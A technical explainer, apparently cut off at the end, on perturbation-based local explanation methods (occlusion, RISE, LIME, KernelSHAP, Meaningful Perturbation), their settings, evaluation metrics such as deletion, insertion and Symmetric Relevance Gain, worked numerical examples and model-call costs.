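# Perturbation-based local explanations: how they work, what they cost and how their settings change the result

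## What a perturbation-based explanation is and which choices it requires

A perturbation-based explanation shows which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to its output. The method changes parts of the input, runs the model on each changed version and scores each part by how the output changed. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP are the best-known methods, and together they cover photographs, text and tables. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing methods all work by removing parts of the input and observing the result.

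The four methods just named give local explanations. A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, such as the diagnosis of one patient, whereas a global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole dataset. A symptom that matters for one patient may hardly matter across all patients, and the reverse also happens. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows.

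Perturbation methods treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. They can therefore explain a random forest, a neural network or a model that its owner offers only through a paid interface, and a user can compare quite different models by the same procedure. Gradient methods, the main alternative, calculate how the output would respond to an infinitesimal change in each pixel, which requires the network's weights and internal activations. Some of them also work only on certain network designs. Perturbation methods need more computation, however. A gradient takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network, while the original evaluation of RISE ran the model 4,000 or 8,000 times for each image.

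### Five steps on one photograph

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of several sheep for which the image classifier ResNet50 predicts a cow as well as sheep. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) divides the work of explaining such a prediction into segmenting, sampling, perturbing, predicting and attributing.

The first step is to divide the photograph into regions. RISE starts from a seven-by-seven grid of 49 rectangles. A segmentation algorithm such as SLIC instead groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels, which follow the outlines of the animals more closely. Single pixels make poor regions because most of the information in an image lies in the relations between many pixels, so greying out one pixel hardly changes the output. The regions are words or sentences in a text and columns in a table.

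The next choice is which masks to use. A mask is a list of 49 ones and zeros that marks which regions to keep and which to remove. The simplest plan removes one region at a time and takes 50 model calls, including one for the unaltered photograph. But it can miss regions that matter. If the picture had contained two black sheep, removing either would have left the other, and both might have scored close to zero. Many methods therefore remove several regions at once, usually at random. Trying every combination is infeasible because 49 regions allow about 563 trillion masks.

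A classifier takes a complete image as input, so the removed regions then need replacement content. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that the only option that works for every model is to replace the old values with artificial ones. Decision trees and transformers can skip part of an input internally, but using this ability requires access to the model's internals. Replacements in use include flat grey, the average colour of the training images, blur, noise, a patch from another photograph and pixels painted in by a generative model.

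Calling the model takes the most computation but is conceptually the easiest step. The user must still choose which output to explain. For the masked sheep photographs, the model returns one probability for "cow" and another for "sheep", and each has its own explanation. In another photograph from Petsiuk and colleagues, which shows two birds, ResNet50 gives "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%. The map for "person" mainly highlights the bird on the left.

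Finally, the explainer turns the recorded outputs into one attribution score per region. RISE averages the "cow" probability over all masks that kept the region, aside from some smoothing at the edges. LIME fits a surrogate, a simple linear model that predicts the output from the ones and zeros, and uses its weights as scores. In the sheep example, the RISE map was brightest over the one black animal. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but the map alone cannot confirm it.

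| Step | What the user decides | Typical options |
|---|---|---|
| Divide | The regions | Grid, superpixels, words, columns |
| Draw masks | Which combinations to remove, and how many masks to draw | One at a time, random; 50 to 8,000 |
| Replace | The replacement content | Grey, blur, noise, other data, inpainting |
| Call the model | The output to watch | Probability of one class, prediction error |
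| Score | The formula and its settings | Average, difference, surrogate weights |

### Definition settings and precision settings

According to Covert and colleagues, three choices fully specify a perturbation-based explanation once the features are given: how to remove features, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise each feature's effect. The number of masks affects only how closely the explainer approximates the quantity these choices define.

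A definition setting changes the quantity that the explainer estimates. Suppose a credit model adds one point for every thousand pounds of income, and an applicant earns £40,000. If the explainer removes income by setting it to zero, the output drops by 40 points. If it instead fills in the average income of the bank's customers, and that average is also £40,000, the output does not change and income gets a score of zero. Both results are exact, so more model calls would not bring them closer together. They differ because the first compares the applicant with somebody who has no income and the second with a typical customer.

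A precision setting changes only the random error of the estimate. Two people who explain the sheep photograph with the same regions, the same grey and 400 random masks each will draw different masks and get slightly different scores. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so using four times as many masks halves it, and with enough masks the two sets of scores become practically identical. The number of masks is therefore a precision setting, and so is the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the masks.

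Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran an experiment in which both kinds of trouble occur side by side. They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to split it into six groups. The first three features served for the splitting, and inside each group a different rule, with three active features, fixed the label. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group, recording the top three features each time. The runs did not always select the same features, which is sampling error. But in several groups the 100 runs taken together still favoured the features that split the data over those that mattered inside the group. Repetition could not correct this, because LIME was drawing its perturbed inputs from too wide a neighbourhood. When Zhang and colleagues made the neighbourhood ten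 times narrower for one of these points, the three locally active features emerged. (With a different model, gradient-boosted trees, one of the splitting features remained visible even then.)

Zhang and colleagues list both sample size and neighbourhood as parameters to which LIME is sensitive. Grouping them is unhelpful to someone with a limited budget, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the same quantity, while a narrower neighbourhood changes which quantity is estimated. Neither a wide nor a narrow neighbourhood is wrong in itself. With the wide setting, LIME identified the features that organise the whole dataset.

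The number of masks affects only the precision of the scores, but the rule for drawing them can also change what the scores measure. RISE defines a region's score as the expected output over random masks that keep the region, so the share of regions that a typical mask keeps is part of the definition. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, a region's average marginal effect over all orders in which regions can be added. The rule for drawing masks does not change what KernelSHAP estimates, provided that the weighting corrects for it.

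### Fidelity, stability and the missing ground truth

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does when its input changes. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the same procedure is repeated on the same input. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that some papers use "stability" or even "fidelity" for what others call "robustness". It reserves "robustness" for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A reader who sees a stability figure should check which of these properties it measures.

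A repeatable explanation isn't necessarily informative, since a program that always highlights the top left corner of an image is perfectly repeatable. Fixing the random seed also makes an explainer repeatable, but it only hides the variation from random sampling. Using more masks reduces that variation, though the explanation can still converge to a quantity nobody wanted, as LIME's did in the wide neighbourhood.

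A faithful explanation may not look sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. A faithful explanation of its mistakes has to highlight the snow, which a person marking the animal would leave unmarked. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw such explanations and 3 afterwards, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Petsiuk and colleagues object for the same reason to scoring explanations against boxes that people have drawn around objects. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, and an explanation that correctly highlighted the road would score worse when compared with the box around the car.

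Most models therefore have no known correct explanation against which to check a new one. The exceptions are artificial. Ribeiro and colleagues trained small decision trees and sparse linear classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features the models used, and LIME recovered over 90% of them. Results on such simple models may not carry over to a large network. Synthetic data only partly help, because the known rules describe the data, and a model such as the random forest in the experiment may not have learned them exactly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) write in *FunnyBirds* that the field "inherently lacks ground-truth explanations". They built artificial images of birds from which an experimenter can cleanly remove a beak or a wing to see what the model does without it.

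### Deletion, insertion and Symmetric Relevance Gain

For ordinary images, researchers instead test the scores by running the model on altered versions of the image. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the scores are right, the probability should drop sharply in the first steps, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from an image without content and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Some papers, including *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), call the deletion test pixel flipping. That paper defines the curve as the sequence of outputs f(x<sub>1</sub>), f(x<sub>2</sub>), … , where x<sub>k</sub> is the input with its k most relevant features replaced by a placeholder.

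The placeholder in these tests is also replacement content, so it causes the same problems. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval patch to a plain canvas can make a classifier report a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the original image and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image far from the original.

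Deletion also has a weakness, because its ranking of attribution methods depends on what replaces the deleted content. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows this for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and proves that it happens even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the best deletion order follows that product. If the tester instead adds random noise from the same range to every feature, the best order depends only on the weights.

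Blücher and colleagues proposed Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) as a remedy. The tester removes pixels twice, once with the least influential first and once with the most influential first, and subtracts the second area from the first:

SRG = A(least first) − A(most first)

Suppose the tester measures the "cow" probability at five points, from the full photograph to the empty one. If the least influential pixels are removed first, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.56. If the most influential are removed first, they are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.22. The SRG is the difference, 0.34. If both tests use the same replacement content, removing the least influential pixels first is the insertion test in reverse, because an image without its lowest-scoring 30% of pixels is the same as a blank image with the top 70% restored.

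The subtraction makes the maximum score independent of the replacement content. Let r be the area that a random order produces. It is high if the model can still recognise the rest of the image despite the replacement content, and low if it can't. Removing the most influential pixels first can beat the random order by at most r, and removing the least influential first can beat it by at most 1 − r, so the maximum for each test alone depends on the replacement content. Adding the two gains cancels r and gives a measure that is zero for a random order and at most one. The highest value in the main comparison by Blücher and colleagues was 0.47, for Shapley values. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had already defined this measure as the area between perturbation curves.

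Blücher and colleagues ranked the same explanation methods under 40 combinations of replacement content, region count and model. They got 17 different rankings when they replaced the most influential pixels first, 23 when they replaced the least influential first, and 7 with SRG. SRG is a large improvement, but Picard and colleagues, who tested more methods and more kinds of replacement content, report that it does not entirely remove the rankings' dependence on these choices. The remaining dependence matters when someone uses SRG to tune settings.

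SRG rises with precision, as expected. In Pihlgren and Främling's experiments, the average SRG for RISE scoring with random masks rose from 16.0% with 50 masks to 22.9% with 400, and then only to 25.6% with 4,000 or 8,000. They say it is not known whether a higher SRG also makes an explanation more useful to the person reading it.

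## How the main methods turn perturbed inputs into scores

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP all record the model's output for each mask in a set. They differ in which masks they use and in the formula that turns the outputs into scores. A photograph divided into three regions is enough to show how these choices affect the scores, because it allows only eight masks and a reader can work out every score by hand.

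Suppose regions A and B each contain a black sheep, region C contains grass, and the output to explain is the probability of "cow". The classifier returns 0.10 without the sheep, 0.80 with one sheep, and only slightly more with both. The grass has no effect.

| Regions kept | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.80 |
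| A and B | 0.90 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |

In the formulas below, v(S) is the output when a mask keeps only the regions in S, so v(A, C) is 0.80. Covert and colleagues distinguish three choices. The first two, how to remove a region and which output to watch, determine the eight outputs. The third, the summary, is the rule that turns those outputs into three scores.

### Occlusion removes one region at a time

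In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier finds the object or relies on its surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other places. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual procedure, in which the square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and the recorded changes form a heat map.

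In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable label for each position of the square. When the face was covered and the ball was in view, that label was "tennis ball". Their photograph of a car shows why it helps to watch the network's output rather than its internal features. The strongest internal feature responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

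Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself, so low values on their maps mark the important places. Later work usually turns this round and reports the drop:

score(i) = v(all regions) − v(all regions except i)

For region A this gives 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Region B also scores 0.10, and C scores 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.

These scores are exact, since removing one sheep from the photograph lowers the probability by only 0.10. But a reader could wrongly conclude from them that the sheep hardly matter, when removing both would lower the probability by 0.80. Occlusion understates the importance of each sheep because the model can rely on the other, and Covert and colleagues warn that the same can happen to a whole group of correlated features. A grey square large enough to cover both sheep would have scored 0.80, four times the sum of the two separate scores.

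The reverse procedure starts from an empty image and restores one region at a time, scoring each region i as v(i) − v(none). It gives A and B 0.70 each and C zero. The scores of the two sheep add up to 1.40, although the whole photograph raises the output by only 0.80. The sum is larger because each sheep's score includes an effect that the other could also have produced.

### RISE averages the outputs of the masks that keep a region

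RISE removes many regions at once. Petsiuk and colleagues score each pixel by the expected output over the masks that keep it:

score(i) = E[ f(image × mask) | the mask keeps i ]

Multiplying the image by a mask sets the removed pixels to zero. The classifier's output should tend to be high when the mask happens to keep the pixels its output depends on.

To make a mask, RISE sets each cell of a small grid to one with probability p and to zero otherwise. It then enlarges the grid until it is slightly larger than the photograph and cuts out a photograph-sized piece at a random position. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and a seven-by-seven grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide, the enlarged mask measures 256 by 256, and the cut can shift by up to 32 pixels in each direction. Because of these shifts, the finished map doesn't follow the lines of one fixed grid.

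Petsiuk and colleagues didn't mask each pixel separately because slight changes to scattered pixels can swing a network's output in ways that have little to do with the content of the picture. Another reason was that a photograph of this size would have 2<sup>50,176</sup> possible masks, and a larger space of masks requires more samples. The enlargement uses bilinear interpolation, which smooths the borders between cells, so it dims pixels near a border rather than removing them.

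After running the model on N masked images, RISE estimates the score by adding up the masks, each weighted by its output:

score(i) ≈ (1 / (N × p)) × Σ f(image × mask<sub>n</sub>) × mask<sub>n</sub>(i)

A dimmed pixel counts in proportion to its brightness. Covert and colleagues omit this smoothing and describe the score as the mean output when a region is included.

In that simpler version, setting p to one half makes all eight masks of the three regions equally likely. The four masks that keep region A give outputs of 0.80, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, so A scores their average, 0.85. By symmetry, B also scores 0.85. The four masks that keep C give 0.10, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90, so C scores 0.65.

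A score of 0.65 looks odd for a patch of grass that has no effect on the output. It is correct, however, because the average output really is 0.65 when a mask keeps the grass. The average is also 0.65 when a mask removes the grass, but RISE doesn't report that number. Let m be the average output over all masks, and let d(i) be the average output with region i minus the average output without it. Since a share p of the masks keeps the region,

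score(i) = m + (1 − p) × d(i)

In the example, m is 0.65. The difference d is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 for each sheep and zero for the grass, so the formula gives 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.85 for each sheep and 0.65 for the grass.

Every RISE score thus contains the offset m. The offset is the same for all regions of one photograph, so it does not change their order, which is what a user should read from the map. The size of a single score means little. A sheep with a score of 0.85 does not contribute 85 percentage points to the prediction, and it is not 1.3 times as important as the grass. Scores from different maps are not comparable, because the offset changes from one photograph or class to the next. The offset also hides evidence against the class. An average of probabilities is never negative, so a region that lowers the probability of "cow" still gets a positive score, though it is below m.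 A user who has kept the recorded outputs can recover the differences by subtracting m from each score and dividing by 1 − p.

The offset also adds random error. RISE divides by the number of masks that should keep a region on average, which is 200 for 400 masks and p = 0.5. If 210 masks happen to keep the grass, its score is about 0.68 instead of 0.65. This error shrinks as the number of masks grows, but the offset does not.

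### LIME fits a weighted linear surrogate

LIME looks for a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues allow several kinds of surrogate but concentrate on linear ones, which add a weight for every region that the mask keeps. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

Here z′ is a mask, z is the corresponding perturbed input, and f(z) is the classifier's output. The squared term measures how far the surrogate's output is from f(z). The factor π(z) gives more weight to perturbed inputs that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated surrogates.

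Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the perturbed and the original input and σ is the kernel width. They suggest cosine distance for texts and Euclidean distance for images. Their penalty is infinite if the surrogate uses more than K regions, so K is a hard limit. In their example with an image network, they set K to 10. Solving this problem exactly is intractable, so LIME approximates the solution in two steps. It first selects K regions with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then fits the weights of the selected regions by least squares.

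LIME draws each mask by choosing at random how many regions to keep and then which ones. This sampling rule affects the result just as the weights π(z) do, because a mask drawn twice as often counts twice as much in the sum.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to "Atheism". The classifier's fault was not apparent from the accuracy figure, and recognising it from the weights took a person who knew what the words meant.

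Suppose LIME explains the three-region photograph using all eight masks, weighted equally, with no penalty. Because the masks are balanced, each region's weight is the average output with the region minus the average output without it. This gives 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 for both A and B, and 0.65 − 0.65 = 0 for C. The regression removes the offset that remains in RISE's scores.

The score of 0.40 lies halfway between the 0.70 that a sheep adds when it is the only one and the 0.10 that it adds when the other is already there. No single weight can express both, as the predictions of the surrogate show:

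| Sheep kept | Classifier | LIME surrogate, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The surrogate is off by 0.15 on every mask, and for the intact photograph it predicts an impossible probability of 1.05. It still accounts for 78% of the variance of the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They propose estimating how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples and showing the user the result, which is good advice because the scores 0.40, 0.40 and 0 don't show the misfit.

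The limit K can also hide important features. If K were 1, LIME would have to drop one of two equally important sheep, and the explanation would show a score of 0.40 for one and nothing for the other. LIME also cannot explain some model behaviour, whatever the settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain.

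### Shapley values and the regression that recovers them

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the properties that scores ought to have. They consider explanations that begin with a base value and add one score for each region, and they require three things:

- **Local accuracy.** For the original input, the base value and the scores add up to the output of the model.
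- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before, whatever other regions are present, its score does not fall.

Only one set of scores, known in game theory since 1953 as the Shapley values, has all three properties. To calculate a region's Shapley value, we add the regions to an empty image one at a time, record how much the output changes when that region is added, and average this change over all possible orders. In three of the six orders of A, B and C, region A comes before B and raises the output by 0.70. In the other three, it comes after B and raises the output by 0.10. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.40. Region B's value is also 0.40, and C's is zero because adding it never changes the output.

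For d regions the formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ s! × (d − s − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain region i, and s is the number of regions in S. The factorial factor is the share of orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

The Shapley values of the three regions add up to 0.80, the difference between the model's outputs for the full photograph and the empty one. LIME with equal weights produced the same three scores but a base value of 0.25 instead of 0.10, so its total of 1.05 exceeds the model's output of 0.90 and violates local accuracy.

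KernelSHAP calculates Shapley values by a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that this works if the regression has no complexity penalty and gives a mask that keeps s of d regions the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose s) × s × (d − s) ]

This kernel weights nearly empty and nearly full masks alike, and far more heavily than masks in between. With ten regions, a mask that keeps one region has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME's own kernel favours only nearly full masks. For the completely empty and completely full masks, the formula divides by zero, which makes the weight infinite. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), KernelSHAP treats these two masks as hard constraints, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both.

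In the example, the base value must then be 0.10 and the three scores must add up to 0.80. The other six masks each have a weight of one third. The best fit again gives scores of 0.40, 0.40 and 0, but the surrogate's predictions differ from those of the equal-weight surrogate. They are exact with no sheep or both sheep, but with one sheep the surrogate predicts 0.50 and the classifier returns 0.80. KernelSHAP's scores add up to the right total, but its surrogate can still predict poorly when half the regions are missing.

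The two regressions give the same scores here only because no more than two regions matter. Suppose instead that C contained a third black sheep, that any one or two sheep gave 0.80, and that all three gave 0.90. The Shapley values would be 0.27 each and add up to 0.80. LIME with equal weights would give 0.20 each, or 0.60 in total. More samples would not close this gap. Lundberg and Lee explained two decision trees, one that used all ten of its input features and one that used three out of a hundred, and reported that LIME's scores could differ significantly from the Shapley values.

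### Whether the Shapley value deserves its special status

Lundberg and Lee regard the uniqueness result as a strong reason to prefer Shapley values. They also tested whether people divide credit the same way. In one test, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. Thirty people divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other test, three men were paid according to the best score among them. They had answered five, four and zero questions correctly, so they received $5, which 52 people divided among them. Participants' answers in the two tests agreed much better with Shapley values than with the scores of LIME or of a third method, DeepLIFT.

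The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and nothing for the three men. Occlusion would give each symptom −3, since a patient with both symptoms who loses the cough goes from 2 to 5. It would credit the first man with $1 and the other two with nothing, which leaves $4 unexplained. Lundberg and Lee had asked the participants to assign credit for a result, the problem the Shapley value was designed to solve, and most people would probably find occlusion's answers to that question strange. But a doctor who wants to know how the model's score would change if the cough cleared up needs occlusion's −3.

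The uniqueness result also holds only for a given way of removing a region, because different replacement content leads to different Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes the same limitation. By default, KernelSHAP replaces removed values with values from reference data, ignoring the values that remain, so the result depends on assuming that the features are independent.

Covert and colleagues still consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, because it accounts for how regions interact and divides up the whole change in the output. But they also cite a user study in which people understood charts of Shapley values less well than simpler explanations and found the charts more tiring to read.

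### Meaningful Perturbation searches for one good mask

The methods so far score regions by combining the outputs of many masks. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single mask instead. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to remove as little of the image as possible while making the probability of the class as low as possible:

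minimise λ × (area removed) + f(masked image)

The setting λ determines how much the probability must fall for each extra bit of area removed. In the preservation game, the aim is to keep as little of the input as possible while the probability stays high.

The mask can partially dim or blur a pixel, so the search can use gradient descent. Each step calculates how a small change in the mask would affect the output, then adjusts the mask in the better direction. The published examples use 300 steps. Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic, but each step needs the model's gradient, so someone who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs can't use the method as published.

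The search can also find unnatural patterns that disrupt the network's output. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. Fong and Vedaldi countered this by starting from a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalising rough masks and shifting the image slightly at random during the search. They also preferred blur because flat colour and noise can more easily create sharp contrasts.

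A user can check a mask of this kind by editing the photograph. For a picture of a truck, the mask covered the upper half of the vehicle, whereas a heat map from contrastive excitation backprop highlighted the rear bumper. That method passes a signal for one class backwards through the network. Obscuring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, and obscuring a box based on the mask lowered it considerably. The comparison favours the mask, because the search that produced it had minimised this same probability, but the prediction clearly did not depend on the bumper.

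Suppose each region in the three-region photograph has an area of 1 and λ is 0.2. In the deletion game, the quantity to minimize is 0.90 with nothing removed, 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.00 with one sheep removed, and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 with both removed, so the best mask removes both sheep. In the preservation game, one sheep is enough, because keeping the second would add 0.20 to the area penalty and only 0.10 to the probability. The result then shows either A or B, chosen arbitrarily. Covert and colleagues warn that methods which select a set of regions may pick only one member of a correlated group, and that this can mislead users. The two games give different results for the same classifier because deletion looks for all the regions that must be removed to lower the probability, while preservation looks for the smallest set that keeps it high.

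### One regression behind most of the scores

Covert and colleagues found that LIME's regression, without the complexity penalty, exactly reproduces several of the other methods if the user changes only the weights of the masks. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power that averages a region's effect over all sets of other regions rather than over all orderings of the regions.

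| Method | What the score measures | Masks that count in the regression | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop in output when only this region goes | Full mask and those that remove one region | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Each region alone | Rise in output when only this region is present | Empty mask and those that keep one region | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | Average output with the region minus average output without it | All, equally | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
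| KernelSHAP | The region's share of the total change from empty to full | All, with the Shapley kernel | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RISE | Average output when a mask keeps the region | (none; it averages directly) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

As the first row shows, a surrogate with the occlusion scores exactly matches the classifier's output for the intact photograph and for all three photographs with one region missing. For an empty image, it would predict 0.70, although the classifier returns 0.10. Occlusion thus describes the model accurately close to the original input and poorly far away from it. LIME's scores approach the occlusion scores as its kernel width shrinks, provided that the complexity penalty is off.

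RISE is the exception in the table, but it is closely related to the Banzhaf value, which is the average output with the region included minus the average output with it removed. RISE scores a region by the first average alone. Covert and colleagues note that the Banzhaf value did not inspire RISE.

Two explanations can also disagree because of the other two choices. For images, Covert and colleagues list occlusion, RISE and LIME as methods that use essentially the same kind of replacement, a fixed value such as zero or grey, and measure the same output, the model's prediction. If their scores for one photograph differ even though the regions and the grey are the same, the difference comes from the summary and random error. KernelSHAP normally takes its replacement content from other data, so when its scores differ from LIME's, a user can't tell whether the Shapley kernel or the replacement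 is the cause until both methods use the same replacement. Such swaps are always possible because the three choices are independent. Covert and colleagues combined them freely and tested more than 60 new methods.

The choice of output affects the scores even when the class stays the same. Some methods use the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, rather than the probability. On this scale the outputs 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 become −2.20, 1.39 and 2.20. Occlusion then gives each sheep 0.81, and each sheep's Shapley value is 2.20. The occlusion score rises from a quarter of the Shapley value to more than a third, although the photograph, masks and classifier are unchanged. The step from 0.80 to 0.90 is larger in log-odds than an equal step in the middle of the probability scale, so adding the second sheep accounts for a larger share of the total change.

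Other methods measure how perturbations change the prediction error, which requires the correct label. Their scores show whether a region makes the prediction more or less correct. If the correct label is "sheep" and the black animals push the classifier towards "cow", those animals can receive negative scores, even though they score highest when the method explains the probability of "cow".

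## How many model calls one explanation needs

The three-region photograph needed only eight model calls. An explanation of a real photograph usually takes a thousand or more, because each mask produces a new image that the model has to process in full. Turning the outputs into scores takes little computation by comparison. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, treats that step as negligible and counts only the calls.

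The model calls used to explain one photograph can't be reused for another, because greying out the same corner hides different content in each. Explaining 1,000 photographs with 4,000 masks each therefore takes four million calls, compared with 1,000 to classify them.

A user can reuse the same calls to explain both "cow" and "sheep" in one photograph. The LIME library does this by default for the five most probable classes of an image. A user can also summarize the same outputs in several ways. For instance, if every mask is equally likely, one set of calls gives both the simplified RISE scores and the equal-weight LIME scores.

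### Counting the calls for one photograph

For occlusion, the number of calls depends on the size of the square and the step by which it moves. If the image is W pixels wide and high, the square is w pixels wide and the step is s pixels, then

calls = [ (W − w) / s + 1 ]²

with the division rounded down. A 29-pixel square that moves three pixels at a time across an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 195 / 3 + 1 = 66 positions in each direction. That makes 4,356 calls, plus one for the unaltered photograph. With a step of one pixel the count rises to 38,416. A 32-pixel square with a 32-pixel step needs only 49, one for each cell of a seven-by-seven grid.

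With a smaller step, occlusion uses these extra calls to measure the same kind of drop at more positions, which makes the map finer. The calls don't reduce random error, because occlusion has none.

In RISE, the user sets the number of masks directly. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every possible mask, so the user cannot choose the number. A seven-by-seven grid has 2<sup>49</sup> possible masks, so one explanation would take nearly 18,000 years at a thousand calls per second.

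A program that evaluates the Shapley formula separately for each of d regions makes d × 2<sup>d</sup> model calls, according to *llmSHAP*. Storing and reusing each output reduces this to 2<sup>d</sup>, so ten regions need 1,024 calls instead of 10,240. Even with storage, each additional region doubles the number of calls.

*llmSHAP* also has a variant that calculates Shapley values within a window of neighbouring regions, holds everything outside the window fixed, and averages each region's scores over the windows that contain it. A text of 20 sentences has 16 windows of five sentences, which take 16 × 32 = 512 calls instead of about a million. However, the window is a definition setting. If two sentences contain the same information but never share a window, the method never varies them together and can miss their joint effect.

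### What the libraries do by default

Many users keep their software's default number of perturbed inputs. The LIME library defaults to 1,000 for an image and 5,000 for a row of a table. ELI5, a separate library with its own LIME explainer for text, also defaults to 5,000, and its documentation warns that using more takes more processor time and memory.

By default, KernelSHAP in the SHAP library draws 2d + 2,048 masks for d features. This number grows slowly, from 2,072 for 12 features to 2,248 for 100. It is enough to cover every possible mask for up to 11 features, but only a tiny fraction of them for 49 regions.

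| Method | Settings for a 224 by 224 image | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 32-pixel square, 32-pixel step | 49 |
| LIME | Library default | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP | Library default, 49 regions, one replacement image | 2,146 |
| RISE | Original evaluation | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| Occlusion | 29-pixel square, 3-pixel step | 4,356 |
| Occlusion | 29-pixel square, 1-pixel step | 38,416 |
| Exact Shapley values | 49 regions | 563 trillion |

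The KernelSHAP figure in the table assumes a single replacement image. For tabular data, users normally supply many background rows as reference data, and KernelSHAP runs the model once per row for every mask and averages the outputs:

model calls = masks × background rows

KernelSHAP evaluates the model once per background row for each mask, so the SHAP library's documentation is easy to misread when it describes the number of masks as the "number of times to re-evaluate the model". *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) also reports that KernelSHAP needs thousands of model evaluations per input. But the formula gives a much higher number for one of the paper's datasets, which describes dry beans by 16 features. With the paper's default settings and 100 background rows, explaining one bean takes 2,080 masks × 100 rows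 = 208,000 evaluations.

For larger problems, the SHAP documentation recommends using a single reference value or a summary of the background data. A single reference row would cut the number of model calls for the bean to 2,080. It would also change the baseline for the explanation, because a model's output for an average bean generally differs from its average output over many beans.

### How much precision additional masks buy

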